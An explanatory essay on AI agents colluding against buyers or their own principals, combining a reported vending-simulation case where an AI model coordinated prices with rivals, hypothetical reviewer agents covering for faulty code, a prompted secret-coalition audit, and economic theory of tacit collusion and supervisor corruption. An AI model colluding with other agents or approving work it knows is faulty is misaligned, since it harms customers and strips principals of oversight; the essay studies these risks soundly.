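# When AI agents coordinate with each other against the people they serve

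## What it means for AI agents to coordinate against their principals

Businesses and individuals increasingly leave decisions to AI systems that set prices, place bids, negotiate purchases, write software or check another system's work. An AI system that makes decisions for someone is an agent, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal. If a hardware shop lets an AI assistant set its prices, the shop is the principal and the assistant is its agent. Many of the newest agents are language-model agents, in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, reads a written prompt and a record of events so far and produces the next decision.

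AI agents usually share a market or a job with other agents. Competing shops may each use a pricing assistant, and a company may use one agent to check another's work. Agents collude when they coordinate at the expense of someone outside their group. In explicit collusion, they reach the arrangement by communicating. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a human example, in which two Sydney waste firms, Bingo Industries and Aussie Skips, agreed to raise their prices for building and demolition waste. An Australian court fined them AU$30 million and AU$3.5 million respectively. Tacit collusion has the same effect without any message or agreement. For example, two petrol stations on the same road can see each other's prices. If each has learned that the other matches every price cut within the hour, neither gains by cutting,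 so both keep their prices high.

Language-model agents have already colluded explicitly in tests. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by Andon Labs, a company that has agents run simulated vending-machine businesses. The model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later wrote, "my pricing coordination worked".

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) points out that the line between explicit and tacit coordination is less sharp for software than for people. A sales agent that also writes product listings can include a phrase that shoppers read as advertising and rival agents read as a proposal to coordinate. The distinction matters legally because competition authorities mostly pursue agreements. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*,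 argues that programs which choose their pricing rules without human intervention do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American ban on agreements in restraint of trade.

### Who loses

Collusion has a victim, but not always the same one.

In the familiar case, agents of competing sellers keep prices high, so their own principals earn more and customers pay more. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that price collusion differs from most failures of multi-agent systems because the organisation that deploys the agent typically benefits. Buyers' agents can also collude against a seller, for example by keeping their bids low in an auction so that the auctioneer's client earns less.

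An agent can also harm its own principal in a way that benefits another agent's principal. A seller's agent might leave customers to a competitor it could profitably undercut, or a purchasing agent might stop bargaining with a supplier's agent when it could still have gotten a discount.

Finally, several agents may serve one principal and cover for each other. Suppose a company has one agent write code and another review it, and the reviewer approves code it has recognised as faulty. The company gets faulty code and loses the safeguard it had set up. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of agents that share a joint task, includes an extreme version in which a prompt tells some of the agents that they belong to a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward by disrupting the others. Results from agents that comply show how much damage a covert coalition could do, but they are not evidence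 that agents form one without being told to.

Most research is about whether sellers' agents raise prices for buyers. Writers on AI safety often cite it when they worry that agents will betray the people they work for, but high prices alone are not enough evidence for that concern.

### A market with four sellers

A simple simulated market makes the differences measurable. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) set up the market with two sellers in its baseline experiments, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended it to four language-model agents from different companies. Each firm sells one product, each unit costs 1 to supply (the marginal cost), and all four firms set their prices at the same time in every round.

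Economists call the buyers' behaviour in this market logit demand. Every buyer picks one of the four products or buys nothing. A product becomes more attractive as its price falls, and the share of buyers who choose it depends on how attractive it is compared with the other three and with going home empty-handed. The response is gradual. A seller slightly dearer than its rivals keeps many of its customers, since the products differ somewhat and some buyers prefer that one. In Lee's version, seller *i* with price pᵢ attracts the share

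exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + … + exp((2 − p₄)/0.25) + 1],

where 2 is the quality of each product, 0.25 expresses how much the products differ, and the final 1 stands for buying nothing. A firm's profit is this share multiplied by its price minus 1.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, 1.33, no seller can gain by changing its price alone (a Nash equilibrium of a single round), and each earns 0.08. At the monopoly price, 2.05, the four sellers' joint profit is highest, and each earns 0.20. With two sellers, the benchmarks would be closer together, at about 1.47 and 1.93. Adding sellers therefore increases both competition and the profit sellers can gain by avoiding it.

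The collusion index, written Δ, is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If the firms earn 0.14 each on average, Δ is (0.14 − 0.08) ÷ (0.20 − 0.08), or 0.5. Lee's demand formula gives the following values when all four sellers charge the same price.

| Common price | Profit per firm | Buyers who buy nothing | Δ |
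|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competitive) | 0.08 | 2% | 0 |
| 1.60 | 0.14 | 5% | about 0.5 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.20 | 24% | 1 |
| 3.00 | 0.03 | 93% | about −0.4 |

At 1.60, the sellers have moved little more than a third of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but they already collect half of the extra profit. At the monopoly price, nearly a quarter of buyers give up, and the rest pay about 50% more than under competition. The last row shows that Δ is not a reliable measure of harm to buyers. If sellers raise prices far enough above the monopoly price, they lose so many customers that Δ turns negative, even though buyers are worse off than at the lower prices. Lee therefore reports prices alongside Δ.

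### From high prices to disloyal agents

Lee prompts each agent to maximise its firm's cumulative profit over the long run. An agent that helps hold the price near 2.05 is following that instruction and serving its principal well, at the buyers' expense. It would depart from the instruction if it sacrificed its principal's profit to a rival, but the price level alone cannot show whether this has happened.

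Suppose three agents charge 2.05 and the fourth cuts to 1.50. The fourth firm's profit rises to 0.34 for that round, and each other firm's profit drops from 0.20 to 0.08. If the three keep charging 2.05, their principals keep losing profit to the fourth firm. By the demand formula, any one of them could cut to about 1.46 and, with the other prices unchanged, earn about 0.21 instead of 0.08. To claim that an agent works against its principal, one must compare what the principal earned with what a better strategy would have earned. The comparison must include the rivals' later reactions, because holding the price at 2.05 for a few rounds may earn more overall if prices recover.

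A loss does not prove coordination, because a slow or confused agent also loses money to its rivals. Stronger evidence would be an agent holding back against some rivals while competing hard against others when the payoffs were identical, or messages between the agents that explained the restraint.

When a checker approves a worker's bad work, it is hard to tell whether the checker is complicit or shares the worker's blind spot. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A checker can therefore approve bad work because it makes the same mistake as the worker. To establish a cover-up, a researcher has to show that the checker detected the fault and approved the work anyway, or at least that it misses more faults in its partner's work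 than in equally faulty work from an agent it has no ties to.

The pricing experiments are relevant to this case only if the agents gain something when bad work gets through, for instance because the company scores both of them on finished tasks. Their relationship to the company would then be roughly like that of colluding sellers to their customers. Without that assumption, the experiments support the narrower but still useful claim that agents can arrive at a joint course of action without exchanging a message.

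### Collusion, coincidence and cooperation

Researchers define collusion differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* makes secrecy part of the definition. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, require neither secrecy nor intention, because the victim suffers the same harm without them. They compare two ways a group might behave. One is weakly collusive relative to the other if every colluder does better under it and every victim does worse. It is strongly collusive if both are also Nash equilibria. In the four-seller market, if buyers count as players, a price rise from 1.33 to 2.05 is weakly collusive. It is not strongly collusive if the sellers meet only once, because a seller could profit by cutting its price to 1.50. Repeated meetings can change that. Many economists use the word "collusion" only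 when sellers interact repeatedly, rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts, though whether high prices without punishment count is disputed.

The definition from Foxabbott and colleagues works well for sellers' agents but poorly for disloyal ones. If an agent's payoff is its principal's profit, an agent that gives way to a rival counts as a victim. It counts as a colluder only if we assume it has a payoff of its own, and Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, doubt that language models have coherent preferences from which to derive one. They propose a definition that doesn't depend on payoffs, under which a group colludes if its members communicate and then take actions that the system's operator regards as harmful and that they would not have taken without the communication. They count watching one another's past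 actions as communication, so their definition also covers tacit collusion.

The last condition separates collusion from merely similar behaviour. If the cost of supplying a unit rose from 1.00 to 1.20, the competitive price in the four-seller market would rise to about 1.53. All four agents could move to that price without coordinating, and an observer who had missed the cost increase would think the price was well on its way to the monopoly level. Reid and colleagues describe a similar pattern among shoppers, in which one energy retailer trims its price and thousands of consumers' agents switch to it at once because they all read the same signal. No agent in either case bases its choice on an understanding with the others. Testing for such an understanding would require rerunning events without the communication, which is often impossible. Rose and colleagues therefore settle for a working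 definition that requires only a correlation between communication and harmful action. This definition can be applied to ordinary records, but it cannot rule out a common cause.

Much coordination is welcome. A company wants its coding agent and its reviewing agent to exchange notes, and two delivery firms may be glad if their agents agree to share a half-empty lorry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion alongside miscoordination and conflict as ways in which groups of agents fail, so a designer who suppresses all coordination to prevent collusion risks causing the other two. Idowu and colleagues call the task of telling useful cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem. It appears even in *Colosseum*'s scoring scale for an AI judge of agents' conversations, where a 2 out of 5 means "Mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". The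 wording of a conversation may not be enough to tell the two apart without knowing whose interests the agents were supposed to serve and who was harmed.

### How independent the agents are

Coordination is more surprising between agents that have little in common than between agents that are nearly identical, and "independently trained" can describe both. Agents from different developers are the least alike, such as the four models in Lee's mixed markets, which come from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The sellers in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues are more alike, because they share a design but learn separately. They use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Each seller keeps its own estimates and treats its rival's prices as part of its environment, but both run the same algorithm with the same settings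 and learn while competing with each other, typically for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

Copies of a single model that run under different prompts are the closest of all. One copy may work for a shop and another for its competitor, with separate instructions and memories but the same training. Given the same prompt and price history, each possible answer is as likely from one copy as from the other. Lee observes that tacit collusion requires sellers to find a common price to aim for and to predict how rivals will respond to a cut, and that both are easier when rivals use the same decision rule. A copy that picks the price that looks natural to it has a good chance of matching the other copies.

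The evidence on whether this makes copies collude more is mixed. Lee cites work by Papachristou and Yuan in which language models forming networks preferred to link to models like themselves. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues on firms that choose quantities. In that experiment, pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Even so, a high price among four copies shows only that the model coordinates with itself, and most experiments on algorithmic pricing have used sellers that all run the same algorithm. Real markets will contain a mix of models, but they will also contain hidden copies. Two shops can buy their pricing assistants from different vendors that rent the same underlying model, and neither shop would ordinarily be able to tell.

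## Theory: how rivals keep prices high without an agreement

Economists use the theory of repeated games to explain how competing firms can keep prices high without an agreement. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can react to each other's earlier choices. Economists developed the theory with human managers in mind, but it requires only a price-setter that values future profit and responds to its rivals, so it also applies to software.

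### The gain from a price cut and the cost of a price war

Suppose all four sellers in the market described above charge the monopoly price of 2.05, so each earns 0.201 per round. If one of them cut its price only slightly, it would gain few buyers, because the products differ. A price near 1.33 would attract many buyers but earn little on each. The most profitable cut is to about 1.61, at which the seller would serve 59% of all buyers and earn 0.355.

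In a single round, that gain would be reason enough to cut. Suppose instead that the sellers meet every round and follow a rule economists call a grim trigger. Each charges 2.05 as long as everyone has done so, but charges the competitive price of 1.33 forever once anyone has cut. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) analysed strategies of this kind and showed that they can make restraint profitable for each firm acting alone.

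Whether restraint pays depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a seller values one unit of profit next round relative to one unit now. Let C be the profit from colluding (0.201), D the profit in the round of the cut (0.355) and N the profit at competitive prices (0.0815). The two options are worth

never cutting: C + δC + δ²C + … = C ÷ (1 − δ)

cutting now: D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN ÷ (1 − δ)

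Never cutting is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N) = (0.355 − 0.201) ÷ (0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56.

The price cut raises the seller's profit by 0.154 for one round, then lowers it by about 0.12 in every later round. If the seller gives all rounds equal weight, two rounds of punishment are enough to leave it worse off. It would still cut its price if it valued next round's profit at less than 56% of this round's.

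The threat also has to be believable. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) stress in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that retaliation deters nobody unless the firms would want to carry it out when the time came. A return to 1.33 is believable because once the others charge 1.33, no seller can do better by charging anything else. Firms can also threaten something harsher, such as a temporary price war with profits below the competitive level, but then they need a long-term reason to bear the cost.

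A lower shared price is easier to sustain. At 1.60, where the sellers collect half of the extra profit, a seller gains so little from the best price cut that the threshold falls to about 0.26. Sellers too impatient to sustain the monopoly price may therefore achieve a good part of the increase.

Ordinary businesses are far more patient than this requires. Ivaldi and colleagues note that if a firm can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate R per round, its discount factor is 1 ÷ (1 + R). A threshold of 0.56 therefore corresponds to an interest rate of 78% per round, and a round may last only a day. A shop that discounts the future at 20% a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.9995.

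An agent may be less patient than its principal, though. An agent instructed to maximise today's profit behaves as if δ were 0, however long the shop intends to stay in business. A seller should also account for the chance that the game will end, multiplying its discount factor by 0.9 if each round has a 10% chance of being the last. If everyone knows which round is the last, grim-trigger collusion fails. Every seller will cut its price in that round, so none has a reason to keep its price high in the round before, and so on back to the first. The length of the game and what the agents know about it can therefore decide the outcome of an experiment.

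The threshold also helps determine whether an agent that keeps its price high is serving its principal. If the principal's δ is above 0.56 and the rivals follow the grim trigger, the agent earns its principal the most it can by holding its price at 2.05. But if the shop is about to close, its δ is below the threshold, and holding that price gives away money to competitors.

### More sellers and slower detection

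Collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. Each seller gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, and a price cut can draw customers from more rivals. In the simplest case, where products are identical and buyers all go to the cheapest seller, Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1 − 1/n for n sellers. Lee's demand formula gives lower thresholds, which also rise with the number of sellers.

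| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Lowest δ that sustains the monopoly price | Same, with identical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 2.23 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

When products differ, a price cut wins only some of the rivals' customers. That weakens the temptation to cut, but it also makes the price war less damaging, because every seller keeps some profit even at the competitive price. In this market the first effect is larger.

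Slow detection also raises the threshold. If the rivals take k rounds to respond, the seller earns the higher profit for k rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.56. The four sellers then need a δ of at least 0.75 if a cut goes unpunished for two rounds, 0.83 for three and 0.89 for five. Software that checks competitors' prices every hour instead of every week can therefore make collusion possible for sellers that could not sustain it before. For a seller with the shop's daily discount factor of 0.9995, however, a cut would have to go unnoticed for about three years before cheating became more profitable than colluding. Delay alone rarely breaks collusion among patient sellers, and uncertainty about whether anyone cheated is a more serious obstacle.

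### Price wars without cheating

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated policing collusion as a problem of information. Firms often cannot see what their rivals charge, so they have to infer secret discounts from the customers they lose. This works quite well in a stable market. If one of the four sellers cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.61, each of the others sees its share of buyers fall from 19% to just under 10% and can guess why without any price data. But if demand also fluctuates on its own, a month of low sales could be due to either a rival's secret discount or weak demand.

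Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model colluding firms that choose how much to produce but cannot observe each other's output. They see only the market price, which depends on total output and on random shifts in demand. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a certain level, the trigger price. They then produce at competitive levels for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. A firm that secretly produces more earns more now but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. If the trigger price and the length of the punishment are well chosen, the expected loss from punishment cancels the gain from cheating, so no firm cheats.

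Price wars still break out because demand is sometimes low, even though every firm knows that the others have kept to the arrangement and that low demand caused the fall in price. If the firms ignored the low price, each would conclude that it could overproduce without consequences, and the arrangement would collapse. Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, based roughly on estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. In each normal week, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger and setting off ten weeks of competition, so a price war starts about once a year.

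Ivaldi and colleagues present a version in which two firms set prices for an identical product. Each sees only its own sales, and in some rounds there is no demand at all. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether there were no buyers or its rival undercut it, so after any such round both firms start a price war, selling at cost for a while. With δ at 0.9, their conditions imply that the price war must last two rounds if demand fails in one round out of ten, but eight rounds if it fails in four out of ten. In the second case the firms spend about three quarters of their time in price wars, so buyers mostly pay the competitive price even though the firms are colluding successfully. If demand fails half the time or more, no price war is long enough to deter cheating.

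Before Green and Porter, economists tended to read repeated price wars as a sign that a cartel kept failing, and some argued that regulators didn't need to step in. Green and Porter showed that the wars can hold the cartel together. They were more cautious about whether firms could set up such a cartel without talking. Firms have to use the same trigger price and the same length of punishment, and Green and Porter thought it natural to assume that such a complicated arrangement came from an explicit agreement. Their equilibrium shows that the arrangement needs no outside enforcement, but not that firms can reach it without talking.

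### Markets that make collusion easier

Transparency helps colluding sellers because it exposes cheating. Stigler illustrated this with discounts offered privately to individual customers. If rivals have a 1% chance of learning about each discount, a seller that gives it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being discovered, and with 1,000 customers discovery is nearly certain. He concluded that sellers would secretly give large buyers a discount but charge small buyers the collusive price, because gaining much business from small buyers would require discounts to many of them. By the same reasoning, collusion works best against buyers who disclose what sellers offer them, above all governments that open sealed bids in public and announce each bidder's price. It works badly where the important buyers keep changing, as in construction, because a seller cannot tell which of its rivals' customers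 would otherwise have bought from it.

Posted online prices are about as transparent as prices can be, and competitors' software can detect any price cut a seller offers to everyone. Personal discount codes and privately negotiated prices bring back some of the secrecy that Stigler described.

When sellers interact often, a cheater has less time to profit before rivals retaliate. If two sellers of an identical product can change their prices only every T periods, the threshold in the model of Ivaldi and colleagues rises from 0.50 to 0.50^(1/T), or about 0.84 when T is 4. They mention that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk to use this effect. A few large contracts give each supplier more to gain from a low bid and make its rivals wait longer to retaliate.

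Similar costs matter because a firm with lower costs has less to fear from a price war. Suppose two firms with a unit cost of 1 sell an identical product to buyers who will pay up to 2. If they split the market at a price of 2, each needs a δ of at least 0.50 to keep to that price. If one firm's cost falls to 0.80, it can win every customer in a price war by charging just under 1 and still earn about 0.20 per buyer, so it now needs a δ of at least 0.60. Firms with different costs also prefer different collusive prices, which makes it harder to settle on one without talking.

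Collusion is easier in a growing market with a fixed set of sellers, because future profits are large compared with today's. It is harder when demand swings up and down, because a seller can wait for a boom, when undercutting rivals is most profitable. In the two-seller model, random swings of 50% above and below the average raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60. Collusion is also harder when outsiders can enter easily, because they compete away future profits and leave sellers with less to lose from a price war.

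### Agents that differ in patience or information

Real pricing agents will not all have the same instructions or data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the repeated game to two sellers that differ in these respects. The sellers can sustain a collusive price only if both discount factors reach the threshold, so the less patient seller limits how high the price can go. In the two-seller version of the logit market, an agent with a δ of 0.95 cannot hold the monopoly price of 1.93 with a rival whose δ is 0.30, because the threshold at that price is 0.39. They could still hold 1.80, where the threshold is 0.26. If the rival's δ is 0, no collusive price is sustainable in the model. In the paper's experiments with language models, however, such pairs still priced somewhat above the competitive level.

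A difference in patience therefore hurts collusion only if it puts one seller below the threshold. Two agents with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.60 can sustain the same prices as two agents at 0.95. The model also assumes that the sellers charge the same price and share demand equally, which rules out giving an impatient seller a larger share to keep it colluding. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, when products are identical, a seller with a share s of the market needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s. Two sellers with discount factors of 0.40 and 0.70 would fail with equal shares, since each would need 0.50, but could succeed if the impatient one got 60% of the market. This does not show whether agents could find such a split without communicating.

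The second result concerns data. Let ρ be the probability that a seller's rival detects a price cut. The seller's threshold then becomes

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)].

In the two-seller logit market, the minimum discount factor a seller needs to sustain collusion rises from 0.39 when its rival detects every price cut to 0.56 when the rival detects half of them and 0.87 when it detects one in ten. If the rival detects none, collusion is impossible. Each seller's threshold depends on its rival's information, not its own. If one shop's agent sees all prices and the other's sees only its own sales, the well-informed agent has the stronger reason to cheat, because its competitor probably won't notice.

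Keppo and colleagues simplify the game by allowing each seller only two prices, collusive and competitive, so a seller that cheats must cut its price much further than it would like. Applied to the two-seller logit market, this restriction would put the threshold at 0.21, compared with 0.39 when a seller can choose its best price cut. The model is useful for predicting which differences between agents weaken collusion, but its thresholds are too low for agents that can choose any price.

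### Auctions with few bidders

The same reasoning applies when agents bid for work. Tolety's *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* models repeated Dutch auctions in which bidders decide when to accept a payout posted by a platform. It derives a closed-form threshold for collusion that depends on credible threats alone. Such collusion harms the platform, or whoever funds the payouts.

An example simpler than a full auction model shows why the number of bidders matters. Suppose a delivery platform raises the payout for each job until one of n couriers' agents accepts, up to a fixed maximum. All couriers have the same costs. Competing agents accept as soon as the payout covers the cost, so nobody makes a profit. Colluding agents all wait for the maximum, and each has an equal chance of getting the job. An agent that accepts a moment earlier gets the job for certain, but the others then compete forever.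 Waiting is at least as profitable if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.50 for two bidders and 0.90 for ten.

The threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.62 if two agents take turns instead of leaving each job to chance, because the agent whose turn it isn't must give up a sure profit now for a job next round. In practice, taking turns has the advantage that everyone can see at once who bid out of turn. Green and Porter mention that makers of high-voltage switchgear once used the phases of the moon to decide which of them would submit the low bid.

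### Many possible outcomes

A discount factor above the threshold makes collusion possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the four-seller game, charging 1.33 in every round, whatever the others have done, is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. When δ is 0.95, grim-trigger rules can sustain any common price from 1.33 to about 2.60, which is well above the monopoly price. Sellers can get stuck above the monopoly price because a seller that cuts its price alone would set off a price war that leaves it even worse off.

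Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone published it. Friedman's version covers outcomes in which every player does better than in the one-round equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin extended it in 1986 to nearly all outcomes in which each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, provided the players are patient enough. The theorem allows so many outcomes that it predicts very little. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economic theory identifies the possible equilibria of an industry but offers little guidance on which will emerge.

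Finding a high price is also a separate problem from enforcing it, and one can be easy in a market where the other is hard. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of firms that can observe each other perfectly but sell differentiated products. Each firm would see at once what its rivals did, but it may not know whether they had breached the arrangement. A Christmas promotion, for example, might be a normal part of the business or the start of a price war. Human managers can settle such questions by talking to each other, at the risk of prosecution. Agents that cannot communicate have to settle them through the prices they charge. The price they end up at depends on how they learn and what they expect of each other, and neither factor appears in the condition on δ.

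## Theory: how agents of the same principal collude

A principal can do more about collusion among its own agents than a buyer can about collusion among sellers, because the principal chose its agents and decides what to reward. The buyer can do little except buy less. Economists have studied how much this advantage helps the principal since the 1980s. Their models describe people and firms, such as a foreman who covers for his workers or two suppliers who rig their bids to the same customer.

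### A supervisor who hides evidence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with three levels: a worker, a supervisor who observes the worker, and a principal who relies on the supervisor's report. In Tirole's example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal must pay on delivery, before it can judge quality, so the supervisor inspects a sample.

If the principal can see every payment between the supervisor and the worker, it can give the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, and the principal can cut the worker's pay for each faulty part as if it had inspected the parts itself. This fails once the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, because they can report no faults and share the pay the worker keeps. To make them report a fault, the principal would have to pay them at least as much in total as for a clean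 report, but then bad work would not reduce their combined pay. Hiring a supervisor is therefore useless in this example. The same happens if the supervisor hires the worker as a subcontractor on terms the principal doesn't control, an arrangement that resembles an AI agent launching and instructing other agents.

Tirole calls the example extreme. If the principal later sees a sign of quality, such as customer complaints, it can tie the supervisor's pay to it. In his 1986 version, the supervisor has hard evidence that it can hide but not forge, and the principal can buy that evidence. The mechanism has three steps.

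1. The supervisor finds proof that a part is faulty. If the principal learns of it, the worker will lose future business worth 100, so the worker would give up to 100 to suppress the proof.
2. Secret payments are awkward and lose value on the way. Suppose they lose 40%, so a favour that costs the worker 100 is worth 60 to the supervisor.
3. The principal offers the supervisor a reward for the proof. At 60 or more, the worker cannot outbid it.

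In general, the reward must be at least the worker's stake multiplied by the share of a side payment that reaches the supervisor. If the supervisor and worker could exchange money without loss, the principal would have to pay 100. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) derives this kind of loss from the supervisor's risk aversion instead of assuming it. The principal can also lower the stake. If a reported fault cost the worker only 50, a reward of 30 would be enough, but the worker would have less reason to avoid faults. Tirole argues that the threat of collusion therefore limits how strongly organisations can reward and punish their members.

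### When to tolerate collusion or do without a supervisor

Suppose the supervisor finds proof of a fault in one batch out of ten, and each report saves the company 150 in repairs. An honest supervisor is then worth 15 per batch. A corruptible one, who needs a reward of 60 for each report, is worth only 9, because the company keeps 90 of the 150. If supervisors cost 12 per batch in wages, the company should hire an honest one but not a corruptible one.

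The company may be able to avoid this loss by cutting the supervisor's fixed wage. The reward adds an average of 6 per batch to the supervisor's income, so a supervisor who doesn't mind risk would accept a wage of 6 instead of 12, and collusion would cost the company nothing. The loss remains only if the supervisor dislikes uncertain pay or the company cannot lower the wage.

Sometimes the company does better to let the two collude. If a fault would cost it only 40, it should not pay 60 to hear about it. The company may also not know whether its supervisor is honest. If it offers the reward, it earns 90 per discovered fault with any supervisor. If it offers no reward, it earns 150 per discovered fault with an honest supervisor and nothing with a dishonest one. If more than 60% of supervisors are honest, it should therefore offer no reward and accept that the rest will hide what they find.

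A worker can also pay the supervisor not to inspect. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. In the example, the worker expects to lose 10 per batch from inspections and could offer that amount in advance, which would be worth 6 to the supervisor. If the effort of inspecting a batch is as bad for the supervisor as losing 1, the reward must rise from 60 to 70 to make inspecting worth as much as the bribe. The paper shows that the principal can ignore these advance bribes when supervision takes little effort and is likely to produce information.

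Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022) add extortion, so that the supervisor and the worker can use threats to redistribute their gains. They find that the principal gains nothing from hiring a supervisor who has less bargaining power than the worker, and suggest strengthening supervisors' positions to fight collusion.

### Side agreements between agents with private information

Colluders often have secrets from each other. Suppose two suppliers agree to overcharge a customer and split the gain. They need to know which of them can do the work more cheaply, but each has a reason to misstate its costs to get a larger share. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) looks for collusion-proof contracts, under which agents in this position gain nothing from a side agreement. In its model, which has two agents and two possible cost levels, not knowing each other's costs makes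 it so difficult for the agents to collude that the principal can prevent collusion at no cost, provided the agents' costs are uncorrelated.

If the agents' costs tend to move together, collusion does hurt the principal. Without collusion, the principal can ask both agents about their costs and penalise reports that don't fit together, but colluding agents can agree on matching reports. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, show that the best collusion-proof contract then loses some efficiency, although the loss disappears as the correlation becomes almost perfect. They also prove that the principal loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts, because it can write into the contract whatever the agents would have arranged privately. That reasoning doesn't extend to the company that cannot tell honest supervisors from corruptible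 ones, because it would have to pay the reward to both.

In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) give a more general method, which they call "selling the firm to the agents." In their example, a buyer needs one job done, and each of two suppliers has a private cost between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In a standard auction, the lower bidder gets the job and receives the higher bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, one of them can bid 1, and the buyer then pays 1.

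In Che and Kim's design, the buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the *higher* bidder, who must pay the lower bidder its bid to do the job. A supplier's best bid is 1/2 plus a third of its cost. With costs of 0.30 and 0.60, the bids are 0.60 and 0.70. The cheaper supplier does the job for 0.60 and earns 0.30, while the other receives 0.67, passes on 0.60 and keeps 0.07. The suppliers' joint profit is always 2/3 minus the cost of whoever does the work. The cheaper supplier already gets the job without a side agreement, so such an agreement cannot increase that profit.

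The method works for many kinds of contract if the agents' private information is uncorrelated. If it is correlated, the method fails with two agents but generally works with three or more. Che and Kim list conditions under which collusion remains a problem. In the example, both suppliers' costs exceed 2/3 one time in nine. Both would then lose money, so they would turn the contract down if they could coordinate before signing. The method also makes the agents bear all the risk, so it becomes costly if they dislike risk and may be impossible if they have no cash.

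### When side deals help the principal

Workers who make deals with each other may also do better work. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, and Prescott and Townsend (2000), in *Inequality, Risk Sharing, and the Boundaries of Collective Organizations*, compared two ways to organise workers. In the first, workers form a group in which they see each other's effort, pool their pay and can collude against the principal. In the second, the principal prevents side deals and bases each worker's pay partly on how their output compares with the other's.

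A group of workers can hold its members to an agreed level of effort and spread the effects of bad luck among them. Comparing two workers lets the principal discount luck that they share, because if both have a bad month, the cause is probably not laziness. When their luck is unrelated, the principal learns nothing about effort by comparing them, so the group works better than comparison.

In a standard version of the problem, the better arrangement depends on ρ, the correlation between the workers' luck. Suppose two identical workers dislike risk, their luck is normally distributed, and their pay rises in a straight line with output. For equally strong incentives, the cost of the risk they bear is proportional to (1 + ρ) ÷ 2 in the group and to 1 − ρ² under comparison. The cost in the group is therefore half as high when the workers' luck is uncorrelated, the same at a correlation of 0.5,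 and five times as high at 0.9.

This benefit may not apply to AI agents, since an agent without an income has no financial risk to share. A company could still gain if one agent can see better than the company can whether another is doing its job properly.

### Agents that own no money and sign nothing

AI agents that work inside a company usually cannot pay each other, but they could exchange favours, such as approving each other's work or withholding a complaint. Tirole thought that most secret transfers between people weren't money either. A foreman who covers for his workers gets a quiet workshop, and a defence contractor can give an official a job later. The economist Prendergast points out that exchanging favours also makes it easier to punish people who cheat.

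No court would enforce an agreement to deceive a principal, whether the agents are AIs or people. The models of Laffont and Martimort and of Che and Kim assume that a side agreement is binding once the agents accept it. Tirole attributes enforcement mainly to repeated dealings, and otherwise to honour, social custom or reluctance to hurt someone face to face. The worker also knows what the supervisor found, so it can check whether the supervisor kept quiet, while the principal often cannot. Tirole sees this as one reason organisations move managers around and hire outside consultants.

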